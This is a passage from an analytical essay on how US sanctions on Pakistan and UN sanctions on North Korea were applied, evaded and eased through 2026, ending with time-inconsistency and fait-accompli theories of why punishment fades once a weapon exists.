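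The budget shows no sign of a penalty either. Security aid and reimbursements came to $1.31 billion in fiscal 2005, slightly more than the average of $1.22 billion for the previous three years (Kronstadt 2010, *Direct Overt U.S. Aid and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2011*). Security aid alone nearly doubled, from an average of $183 million to $349 million.

In 2006 the Bush administration gave Khan's sales as its reason for refusing Pakistan a nuclear deal like India's, but the refusal took away nothing Pakistan already had. Harsher treatment of Khan would have been unpopular in Pakistan. Network 20/20's *Nuclear Pride* cites a June poll, taken after an elected government had replaced Musharraf's, in which 67 per cent of Pakistanis said they would support Khan for president.

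### The cuts of 2011 and 2018

From 2007 Congress attached more and more conditions to money for Pakistan, and from 2008 to 2016 presidents waived them. Aid and reimbursements peaked at about $4.5 billion in fiscal 2010. In May 2011 American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. Obama had chosen not to tell Pakistan about the raid in advance. Pakistan closed the supply routes to Afghanistan from that November until July 2012, and Congress refused to reimburse it for those months.

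Even this rupture was partial. Grants for buying American arms were $295 million in fiscal 2011 and $296 million in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2017* (2016). Larger reductions came over the next few years, in military reimbursements and a special fund for fighting insurgents. By fiscal 2016, total aid and reimbursements had fallen to $1.24 billion.

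Congress also began to write conditions that a president could not waive. For fiscal 2015 it authorised up to $1 billion in reimbursements but withheld $300 million of it until the administration certified that Pakistan was acting against the Haqqani network, a militant group fighting in Afghanistan. It raised the withheld amount to $350 million and then $400 million in the next two years. The administration did not issue the certification for any year from 2015 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019). Pakistan therefore did not receive the withheld money, whereas presidents had waived the earlier conditions year after year.

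In 2018 the Trump administration suspended most security aid, again over terrorism. Late that year Trump asked Pakistan to help arrange talks with the Taliban, and American officials credited it with helping. The aid still did not come back, and it reached a low of $87 million in fiscal 2021, the year American troops left Afghanistan.

None of these cuts concerned nuclear weapons, although Pakistan was enlarging its arsenal throughout. The United States did not impose sanctions over proliferation again until 2023 and 2024, when it targeted Pakistan's missile programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's New Long-Range Missile Development* (2026) lists the 2024 measures. In April and September the State Department sanctioned companies in China and Belarus that had supplied the programme, including one that had provided equipment for testing large rocket motors. On 18 December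 it sanctioned the National Development Complex, which is responsible for Pakistan's ballistic missiles, and three of its suppliers. These sanctions freeze any American property the organisations hold and shut them out of the American financial system.

The next day a senior White House official said Pakistan might eventually be able to strike the United States. Pakistan denied any such aim and said its "modest" programme could not threaten a superpower. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies reported that Pakistan was still developing missile technology that could lead to intercontinental missiles. Such a missile could take a decade to complete, so fifteen months is too short to judge the sanctions.

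### Relations in 2026

By the time of that report, relations between American and Pakistani leaders were warmer than at any time since 2011. Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington, describes how Pakistan achieved this in *Understanding the Upswing in US-Pakistan Relations*. In March 2025 Pakistan handed over Mohammad Sharifullah, whom American prosecutors had charged over the 2021 bombing at Kabul airport. It invited American companies to explore for minerals, praised Trump for the ceasefire that ended its fighting with India in May 2025, and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. It then became an intermediary between the United States and Iran, and Vice President JD Vance led a negotiating team to Islamabad in April 2026.

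Pakistan has so far received more attention than money from the United States, which cut its new tariff on Pakistani goods to 19 per cent. In December 2025 the United States also approved a $686 million package to keep Pakistan's F-16s flying until at least 2040, whereas in 1990 it froze delivery of the jets. But Haqqani writes that the United States has approved no sales of new military equipment and that private investment has not arrived. The Friday Times' *US-Pakistan Relations* (2026), an opinion article from November, also finds few economic gains and expects closer scrutiny from Congress.

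Sanctions have also continued. In September 2026 the United States sanctioned the head of a Pakistani defence company and three businesses linked to him for allegedly helping Iran obtain weapons, as IANS's *US sanctions Pakistani defence firm CEO* (2026) reported. Three weeks later Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the US relationship with Pakistan when an Indian journalist challenged him about terrorism.

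Observers disagree about whether the good relations between the United States and Pakistan will last. Haqqani doubts it, because the two governments still have different enemies and Trump is unpredictable. *Why a narrower US-Pakistan relationship may last longer* (Afzal 2026) argues that trade, technology, minerals and counterterrorism each give the two countries a separate reason to cooperate, so the relationship doesn't depend on any single crisis. Trade between them reached $11.5 billion in 2025, up 14 per cent. Minerals are a weaker reason, since danger at Pakistan's huge Reko Diq copper and gold deposit led the mining company Barrick to slow work there in April 2026.

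### Need or quiet bargaining

Many people read this history as proof that American sanctions on Pakistan follow American need. The table sets out the main turns.

| Date | American treatment | American need for Pakistan | Pakistan's weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Aid cut off | Low until the December invasion | Building an enrichment plant |
| 1981 | Sanction waived | High | Plant continues |
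| 1990 | Aid and arms cut off | Falling | President can no longer certify that it has no device |
| 1995 | Economic aid allowed again | Low | Military ban still applies |
| 2001 | Sanctions waived | Very high | Tested in 1998 |
| 2004 | Made a major ally | Very high | Khan's sales exposed |
| 2011–18 | Aid reduced, then suspended | High, then falling | Arsenal growing |
| 2023–24 | Missile sanctions | Low | Longer-range missiles |
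| 2025–26 | Warmer ties, little money | Rising | Missile work continues |

America's need for Pakistan's help explains the sharpest changes in US policy much better than Pakistan's nuclear conduct does. By the time Pakistan became a major ally, it had tested weapons and one of its leading scientists had sold the technology abroad. But that need explains some other changes poorly. No war prompted Congress to ease the Pressler Amendment in 1995, and the United States still had tens of thousands of troops in Afghanistan when aid began to fall after 2011. In 2018, Trump suspended Pakistan's aid but also asked for its help with the Taliban. Anger over the militants also mattered, as did the fact that Congress had stopped trusting presidents with waivers.

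Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building the bomb and, when it failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing and assembling weapons. Many other accounts say it allowed these three friendly states to build the bomb. The declassified papers support Rabinowitz and Miller on Pakistan. Carter wanted to close the enrichment plant, Reagan wanted a 5 per cent limit on enrichment, and Congress wanted a promise that there was no finished device. Officials kept asking for restraint while the sanctions were suspended.

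Each of those demands was weaker than the one before, however, and Pakistan broke Reagan's limit without losing its aid. Only the line against testing held for long, and Pakistan did not cross it until India tested in 1998. Private pressure may have helped, although Pakistan also expected a harsher response if it tested first. The two readings are mostly compatible. Rabinowitz and Miller describe what American officials wanted, while America's need for Pakistan's help better explains how much they were willing to give up to get it. During the Afghan war, they were not willing to enforce a limit on enrichment if it meant losing that help.

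### The limits of a single case

Pakistan regained American aid within six years of its nuclear tests, even though it had let its nuclear technology spread. This shows that a state can regain aid after doing both, but not how often this happens. Few countries border a war that the United States is fighting even once, and Pakistan has done so twice.

We also cannot tell from this history what Pakistan would have done without sanctions. The American arms ban lasted from 1990 to 2001, and Pakistan did not test until 1998. The ban may have delayed the test, or it may have made Pakistan rely more on nuclear weapons because it could not buy enough conventional ones. Perkovich (2006) writes in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that only a few people in Pakistan ever knew the detailed story, that many of them are dead, and that he could not see much of the American intelligence record.

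Comparing the same two countries over time does not hold other factors constant either. Between 1989 and 1990 Soviet troops left Afghanistan, a new American president took office and Pakistan's programme advanced, so the cut-off has at least three possible causes. The table also has only nine rows, and its column on need is a matter of judgement. Inferring that Washington needed Pakistan from how well it treated Pakistan would be circular. MERIP avoided this by making its forecast in 1988, before the cut-off, though forecasts can also be wrong. *Pakistan Struggles to Maintain Strategic Relevance* (Nasir, 2025) reported in April 2025 that Pakistan's attempts to win back American interest had largely failed. Ten weeks later Pakistan's army chief had lunch with Trump at the White House.

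## North Korea under United Nations sanctions

Congress let American presidents waive the sanctions on India and Pakistan, but nobody can waive the United Nations sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council imposed them without an end date, so only a new resolution can lift them, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China) can veto one. Every ban the Council has placed on North Korea since 2006 is still law. But the Council has no customs service or navy, so each state must apply the bans at its own ports, banks and borders. Enforcement by China and Russia, which both border North Korea, matters most.

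### Ten resolutions in eleven years

The UN Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between October 2006 and December 2017, and China and Russia voted for all of them. The count comes from *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), the eleven governments that now monitor the sanctions.

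For the first decade, the Council's sanctions mainly targeted weapons and the ruling elite's luxuries. Five days after the first nuclear test, the Council banned trade in heavy weapons and in goods for the nuclear and missile programmes, and froze the assets of anyone it listed as helping those programmes. It also banned the sale of luxury goods to North Korea, but let each government decide what counted as a luxury. After the second test, in 2009, it widened the arms ban and set up the Panel of Experts. None of these measures restricted North Korea's exports of coal, fish or clothing.

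The Security Council first restricted North Korea's coal exports in March 2016, two months after the country's fourth nuclear test. Coal was North Korea's largest export, and China bought nearly all of it. The Council banned coal and iron exports but exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", and China's purchases of North Korean coal rose that year. In November, after the fifth test, the Council replaced the exemption with a yearly ceiling of $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes, whichever was lower. It banned coal exports outright only in August 2017, after North Korea had launched its first intercontinental missiles.

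| Resolution | Occasion | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second test | Wider arms ban; Panel of Experts |
| 2087 and 2094, January and March 2013 | Satellite launch; third test | More names on the lists; limits on banking and cash |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth test; satellite launch | Complete arms ban; ban on coal and iron exports, with an exemption |
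| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth test | Ceiling on coal exports |
| 2356, June 2017 | Missile launches | More names on the lists |
| 2371, August 2017 | Intercontinental missile launches | Complete ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports and on new work permits abroad; first cap on refined fuel |
| 2397, December 2017 | Intercontinental missile launch | Fuel cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; all workers abroad to go home within two years |

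By the end of 2017, when North Korea had already tested six bombs, the bans covered more than 90 per cent of its 2016 exports, by American officials' calculations. We therefore cannot infer from this history what a ban on coal might have done in 2006, when the country had probably made only a few weapons.

### What the bans did to trade

China's customs figures are the best measure of the sanctions' effect, because China accounts for an estimated 96 to 98 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade. The estimate, by Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, appears in *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters article that also gives the latest trade totals.

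| Period | China bought | China sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.72 billion | $3.34 billion | $5.06 billion |
| 2018 | $0.21 billion | $2.22 billion | $2.43 billion |
| 2019 | $0.22 billion | $2.57 billion | $2.79 billion |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | $2.74 billion |
| January–October 2026 | A little over $0.5 billion | Nearly $2 billion | $2.53 billion |

China's recorded purchases from North Korea fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018. Its sales to North Korea fell by a third, partly because the Security Council had also banned the sale of machinery, vehicles and metals to the country. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and by 4.1 per cent in 2018. North Korea publishes no usable accounts to check these estimates against, but they are consistent with the customs data.

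The customs figures omit some trade. China stopped reporting its crude oil deliveries in 2014, and the Panel of Experts repeatedly described transfers of coal and fuel between ships at sea. Trade therefore fell by less than the figures show, but how much less is unknown.

North Korea's trade deficit gives some idea of what customs figures leave out. In 2019 the country bought about $2.4 billion more from China than it sold there. It must have covered the difference with savings, Chinese credit or aid, or income that customs did not record. The data are Chinese, so this inference does not rely on claims by governments hostile to North Korea.

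In January 2020 North Korea closed its border to keep out Covid-19, and trade with China fell to about $0.3 billion in 2021, far lower than sanctions alone had pushed it. As a result, 2018 and 2019 are the only full years when all the bans were in force and the border was open as usual.

### What Kim asked for in Hanoi

Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018 and met President Trump in Singapore that June. They agreed in general terms to work towards "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula, without a timetable or any relief from sanctions. They met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 but reached no agreement.

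In Hanoi Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, the site where North Korea makes its plutonium and some of its enriched uranium. Trump told reporters that Kim had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety". North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, replied that his side had asked for relief only from the provisions in five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that hurt the civilian economy.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. Of the six resolutions the Council adopted in those years, one only added names to its lists, and the other five contain the bans on coal, textiles, seafood and workers and the cap on fuel. If the Council had lifted those five, North Korea would have remained under an arms ban and asset freezes, but it could have traded almost normally. The United States would have had little left to offer in exchange for the bombs North Korea had already made, or for its enrichment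 plants elsewhere. Reuters' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026) attributes the breakdown to the American demand that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

Kim's request is good evidence that the bans on coal and clothing exports hurt North Korea, because he offered to close his best-known nuclear site to have them lifted. It is weaker evidence that more pressure would have led him to disarm, because he did not offer to give up any warheads. North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022.

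### How China and Russia blocked new measures

China and Russia asked the Council to ease the sanctions in December 2019, a few days before the deadline for sending North Korean workers home. Their draft resolution would have ended the bans on exporting seafood, textiles and statues, allowed the workers to stay abroad, and exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas. They argued that the bans were hurting ordinary North Koreans and that Kim deserved some reward for halting his tests. They circulated a similar draft in late 2021. The United States and its allies opposed both, and neither came to a vote.

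The veto then blocked new sanctions. In its resolution of December 2017, the Council had declared that it would restrict fuel further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. After the launches of 2022, the United States drafted a resolution to cut the cap on refined fuel from 500,000 barrels a year to 375,000. On 26 May, thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. This was the first time a resolution to sanction North Korea had failed since the Council began imposing sanctions in 2006.

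Since then neither side has been able to change the rules. China and Russia cannot repeal the bans, because the United States would veto the attempt, and the United States cannot tighten them. Smaller decisions are deadlocked too. The 1718 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, decides by consensus which ships, companies and people go on the sanctions lists. In December 2025 the United States asked it to list seven ships. China and Russia appear to have put the request on hold until June, according to the February 2026 edition of *DPRK (North Korea)* by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. At the start of May 2026 the committee had no chair, because members could not agree on who should run the Council's various committees that year.

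### The end of the Panel of Experts

Monitoring was easier to stop than the sanctions. The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate regularly, so a single permanent member could end it by voting against the renewal. Russia did so on 28 March 2024, while thirteen members voted to renew and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April, after the Panel had published 20 reports in 15 years.

Russia's ambassador said that the Panel's work had lost touch with reality and that the sanctions themselves should come up for renewal every year. Annual renewal would have let Russia or China end every ban on North Korea with a veto, as Russia had just ended the Panel.

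The governments in MSMT explain the veto differently, pointing out that North Korea had been sending arms to Russia since the autumn of 2023 and that the Panel had started to investigate. The timing supports this explanation. In April 2024, the last month of the mandate, three of the Panel's experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They concluded that it was North Korean and that its transfer broke the arms ban, according to press reports. Russia had wanted to ease the sanctions since 2019, before it needed North Korean ammunition, so it may also have believed what its ambassador said about them.

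Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October. None of them is on friendly terms with North Korea. But the Panel had included a Chinese and a Russian expert, so its findings had to withstand objections from its own members. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), a forecast for May, notes that some Council members seem to feel that MSMT lacks the authority of a body the Council has appointed. It suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more members and explaining how it works.

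### Arms, troops and fuel

North Korea's dealings with Russia are the largest known breach of the sanctions. MSMT's first report covers January 2024 to April 2025. Most of its statements come from individual participating governments, but it does not identify which government made each one. Some of these statements can be compared with independent evidence.

One government told MSMT that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024 alone. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that uses public data, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. It counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap. By March 2026 the centre had raised its estimate to between 8 and 11 million rounds since mid-2023, according to Security Council Report. The two sources now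 broadly agree on the scale.

The evidence that North Korea supplied Russia with missiles is firmer. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined missile remains in Ukraine in 2024 and found Korean lettering and North Korean design features. One missile carried a mark that probably means it was made in 2024, in which case Russia fired it within months of its manufacture. According to one government in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), North Korea delivered at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia that year.

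In April 2025, North Korea and Russia both acknowledged the deployment of North Korean troops. MSMT reported that over 11,000 soldiers had gone to Russia in late 2024 and at least 3,000 more by March 2025. A research institute funded by the South Korean government later counted 21,000 in four deployments up to December 2025. Russian forces trained these soldiers, so Russia broke the Council's ban on military training as well as its ban on arms.

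It is less certain what Russia gave in return. Governments in MSMT reported that it sent at least one Pantsir anti-aircraft vehicle and jamming equipment. They also said that Russia shared data on how the missiles performed, which helped North Korea improve their guidance. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. If Russia did share data that improved the missiles, the sanctions now hold back North Korea's missile programme less than they did before the war in Ukraine, because the programme could not have obtained that data by testing at home.

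Official records can miss much of North Korea's trade, including its fuel imports. The 1718 Committee's website listed deliveries in 2024 of about 60 per cent of the 500,000 barrels permitted that year, based on reports from two member states. The Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October, and estimated that the tankers had taken away more than a million barrels. The estimate depends on how full the tankers were, but they would have had to leave mostly empty to stay under the cap.

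The violations began before Russia's war, and the Panel found that North Korea had exceeded the cap every year from 2018. When the United States asked the 1718 Committee in 2018 and again in 2019 to declare a breach and stop further deliveries, China and Russia held up the request.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and workers abroad

The MSMT's second report, published in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers stole $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion between January and September 2025. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the eleven governments said that organisations already on the UN lists, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency, had carried out many of the operations. The Panel of Experts had earlier investigated 58 suspected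 cyberattacks that took place between 2017 and 2023 and were worth a total of about $3 billion.

Most of the 2025 total comes from one theft, of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The FBI attributed that theft to North Korea. The size of a theft is usually clear because most cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly, but investigators have to infer who was responsible.

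North Korea may not be able to spend all that it steals. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, describes how the probable culprits in a $62.5 million theft from an online game in 2024 struggled to move the money. 38 North calls the MSMT's study one of the most detailed available, but criticises it for treating North Korean computer programmers abroad as an extension of the country's hackers. Many of these programmers mainly earn wages, often from remote jobs they get under false names.

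The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers workers of all kinds. Every state had until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money on its territory. MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 were in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, some of them building military drones. The government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages.

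The estimate is rough, since the top of one range is nearly three times the bottom. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If 101,280 workers brought in $800 million, each earned the state an average of almost $7,900 a year, but MSMT puts average annual wages in Russia at $7,500 and believes that pay is lower in China, where most of the workers are. Computer programmers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may account for the difference.

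MSMT notified 35 countries before publication and included replies that had something new to report. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) lists Argentina, Pakistan, Vietnam and Laos as having acted on MSMT's findings by July 2026. Argentina, for example, froze assets in a money-laundering investigation. China and Russia host most of the North Korean workers. China sent between 10,000 and 20,000 home from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

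### Trade with China recovers

Trade between China and North Korea returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level in 2025 and should pass it in 2026. It totaled $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, so it needs only about $260 million more in November and December to exceed the 2019 total. Even in October, a weak month, trade was $254 million, down from nearly $300 million in September (Sokolin 2026, *North Korea’s trade with China slumps despite new bridge opening*).

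Comparing the trade with its pre-pandemic level is misleading, however, because sanctions had already cut it almost in half by 2019. At its present pace, the total for 2026 will be about $3 billion, against $5 billion in 2017. The recovery is also uneven. China's sales to North Korea rose 11.3 per cent over the year, and its wheat flour exports rose 40 per cent by weight, but at the present pace it will buy little more than a third of what it bought in 2017, when the sanctions had already begun to reduce trade. North Korea's main official exports to China are now wigs, false eyelashes and minerals. Officially, the bans on coal, seafood and textiles still hold.

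The bridge in Sokolin's title is stronger evidence than one month's figures. China and North Korea built this large road bridge over the Yalu river, and it stood unused for 12 years until it opened in October 2026. AsiaOne describes satellite images from late November that show dozens of heavy lorries waiting on the Chinese side. The bridge is legal, and so is most of what crosses it. But governments open a bridge like this when they expect traffic to grow, which suggests that China does not intend to put pressure on North Korea's economy again soon. Joung thinks the sanctions still obstruct large joint projects, including tourism.

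### The position at the end of 2026

Governments that want the UN sanctions enforced now rely mostly on their own sanctions. On 12 October the European Union added three people and four organisations to its sanctions lists, including the Russian property developer Samolet and its chief executive. The EU's reasons included North Korean labour in Russia and an "arms-for-oil" trade that broke bans Russia had approved (The Brussels Times, *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*, 2026). Ten European countries outside the EU, including Ukraine and Serbia, aligned with the decision (The Brussels Times, *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*, 2026).

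On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and one organisation over the schemes to place North Korean programmers in American companies (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). Australia had also imposed measures that month. Also on 28 October, the eleven MSMT states and the EU issued a joint statement (reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions*, 2026). They called on every UN member, "especially permanent members of the Security Council", to carry out the resolutions in full, and repeated the demand for North Korea's complete, verifiable and irreversible denuclearisation.

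National sanctions like these freeze property and block access to banks in the countries that impose them. They can deter a Russian company that borrows or sells in Europe, but have little effect on one that operates only in Russia.

North Korea answered three days later. "Sanctions and pressure may work on the weak but never on us," an unnamed foreign ministry spokesman said (Reuters' *North Korea says sanctions don’t work to deny its status* (2026)). He called the multinational statement a denial of the country's constitutional status as a nuclear power and said that the West was the isolated side, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). In September the ministry had already accused MSMT of fabricating its report on workers, which it said described normal economic cooperation (Reuters' *North Korea says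 new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026)). It also called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States, according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026). A government under sanctions has every reason to say they do not hurt, so these statements are not evidence that they don't, and North Korea asked for relief in Hanoi.

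China and North Korea grew closer in 2026. President Xi visited Pyongyang in June, when *Tungsten and eyelashes* (Ji, 2026) reported that trade between the two countries had reached a nine-year high. This must refer to part of the year, as the total for 2025 was still slightly below that for 2019. Kim went to Beijing at the start of December, on the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982, according to *Kim Jong-un’s State Visit* (Seiler, 2026). The two leaders agreed to defend their countries' sovereignty and security together and to expand economic cooperation, according to Yonhap's *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026). Neither government's account of the talks mentioned nuclear weapons. Analysts in CNA's *What Kim’s state visit reveals about China’s evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) think that China is playing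 down its differences with Kim over the weapons, but they doubt that friendlier relations will give it more influence over him.

The United States has also become quieter on the subject. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 was the first since North Korea left the NPT in 2003 to omit the goal of denuclearising the country, and its defence strategy a month later omitted it too. The joint statement of October 2026 restored the demand, but Kim may well have learned more about American priorities from its absence in the two main strategy documents.

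### How much the sanctions achieved

The Security Council demanded in 2006 that North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons, and by that standard the sanctions have failed. North Korea had plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs in 2003. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and said the country had probably built another enrichment plant. North Korea has missiles that can reach the United States, and it fired about 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025.

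The sanctions may have slowed the growth of the arsenal even though they did not stop it. Those who defend them as containment argue that North Korea would have built more weapons, and faster, if it had been free to sell coal and buy machinery. The collapse of its exports in 2018 and Kim's offer in Hanoi show that the sanctions hurt. But North Korea can mine uranium and make plutonium at home, and a dictatorship can pass shortages on to its people before it cuts its weapons budget. The bans on nuclear and missile parts should matter more to the arsenal than the ban on seafood, but they were evaded too. Conflict Armament Research found recently made foreign components in the North Korean missiles it examined in Ukraine.

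North Korea has also found other income. If MSMT's estimates are right, theft brought in $1.65 billion in nine months of 2025, and workers abroad brought in up to $800 million over the year. The total is not far below the $2.8 billion that South Korea's trade promotion agency estimates North Korea earned from all its exports in 2016. The comparison is crude, because stolen cryptocurrency loses value when it is converted into spendable money, and 2025 included an exceptional theft. It also leaves out whatever Russia pays for ammunition and soldiers. Still, it suggests that the sanctions took away most of North Korea's legal income for good, but a much smaller share of its total income.

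The best candidate for a success of the sanctions is North Korea's halt in nuclear testing since September 2017. The harshest sanctions date from the same months, and fear of harsher ones may have played a part. But India and Pakistan also stopped after a short series of tests, and have not tested again in 28 years, with hardly any sanctions in force. North Korea may have learned what it needed from its sixth and largest test. China, which dislikes tests close to its border, may have privately discouraged a seventh. Grossi reported in November 2025 that the test site was still ready for use.

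How well the sanctions worked depended mostly on what China and Russia wanted at the time. In 2017 North Korea was testing nuclear bombs and long-range missiles, Trump was threatening war, and China had reason to fear both the tests and a war. China voted for the bans, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% the next year. Russia also voted for the bans, and began to break them openly only when it needed shells for its war in Ukraine. The United States similarly eased its sanctions on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help during the wars in Afghanistan.

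This explanation has limits. North Korea evaded the cap on fuel imports even in 2018, when China was enforcing the coal ban, so the sanctions never held completely. China and Russia have also behaved differently since then. China abstained when Russia's veto ended the Panel, it has not been caught buying North Korean arms, and its customs records still show little of the trade the Council banned. It may want to keep North Korea dependent without openly breaking resolutions it voted for, or it may want to avoid American sanctions on its banks. Either motive would keep much of the sanctions in place for now, but neither has much to do with persuading Kim to disarm.

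A seventh nuclear test by North Korea would show how far the Security Council still agrees on sanctions. Eight days after the sixth test, in 2017, the Council voted unanimously to ban the country's textile exports. When North Korea resumed intercontinental missile launches in 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions, although the Council had promised in writing less than five years earlier to respond to such launches.

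## Theories of why punishment fades once a weapon exists

The Security Council had promised to respond to North Korean missile launches, but in 2022 a veto stopped it from doing so. This is an example of what economists call time inconsistency, in which the plan that looks best when a government announces it may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to act. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the classic account.

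One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but if people do, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build houses, and army engineers then build the dams. A promise never to build dams would keep the plain empty if people believed it, but they don't, because the government would have good reason to break the promise once the houses were there.

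Kydland and Prescott model this as a two-period problem. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. When a government chooses both policies at the start, its condition for the best second-period policy includes a term for how that policy changes behaviour in the first period. When it waits until the second period to choose, the term disappears, because nobody can change what they have already done. This happens even if the later government weighs the whole future correctly, so the mistake is not short-sightedness.

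The main purpose of threatening sanctions is to prevent a nuclear test, and that purpose is gone once the test has happened. But governments do keep some promises after their original purpose has passed. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it at once, yet governments continue to honour patents because they want more inventions. A government that imposes sanctions may likewise keep punishing one country to deter others.

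### The sender's choice as an inequality

A sender has reason to keep its sanctions as long as

(chance of reversal × value of reversal) + value of warning others > the sender's own losses + gains from renewed cooperation.

Reversal here means that the target gives up its weapon or, if it has not yet tested one, its programme. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary sender, using invented numbers. Only their relative sizes matter.

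| | Before a test | Just after a test | After a new shared enemy appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reversal | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Value of reversal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance × value | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of warning others | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total for keeping sanctions** | **50** | **30** | **30** |
| Sender's own losses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gains from renewed cooperation | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| **Total for lifting them** | **25** | **25** | **70** |

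Before the test, sanctions are clearly worthwhile. Just after it, their benefits exceed their losses by five points, and only because the warning is worth more while other governments are watching. The sender would lift the sanctions at once if the warning were worth less than 20 points, or if exporters' complaints pushed its own losses from 10 to 16. After the shared enemy appears, the sender would continue them only if the chance of reversal were above 45 per cent, which is higher than it was before the test.

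Jeffrey Kaplow argues in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that governments weigh two similar considerations when deciding whether to punish a state for seeking nuclear weapons. They look at how likely punishment is to change the state's behaviour and how much harm it would do to let the violation stand. He found that states which had joined more of the agreements against proliferation were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites, presumably because other governments feared them less. India doesn't fit this pattern well, because it had stayed outside both the NPT and the test-ban treaty and still won relief within months.

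The inequality has two weaknesses as an explanation. Nobody can measure its terms, so it is easy to infer that the gains from cooperation were large just because a sender lifted its sanctions. It also treats the sender as a single actor weighing all the gains and losses. In the Senate's 1998 wheat vote, members from farm states felt the losses directly, while warning future proliferators had no constituency. A government can therefore drop sanctions even when keeping them would benefit the country as a whole.

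The inequality also leaves out the sender that lifts its sanctions in payment for a smaller concession, such as an end to testing.

### Why the chance of reversal falls

The worked example depends on the drop from 40 per cent to 5, and work on the fait accompli helps to explain why that drop might be so steep. Altman's doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), treats an international crisis as a contest between a challenger that tries to take what it wants by acting alone and an opponent that sets red lines to stop it. Most earlier theory concentrated on threats that force the other side to hand something over. His 2026 book extends the argument to conquest since 1945. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war to occupy a large area, whereas they now more often seize a small one and then try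 to avoid war.

Before acting, the challenger must decide whether to cross a line and risk the response. Afterwards it has the advantage, because it can do nothing while its opponent must start a damaging confrontation to restore the earlier situation. If the opponent has little to gain, it will often let the matter go.

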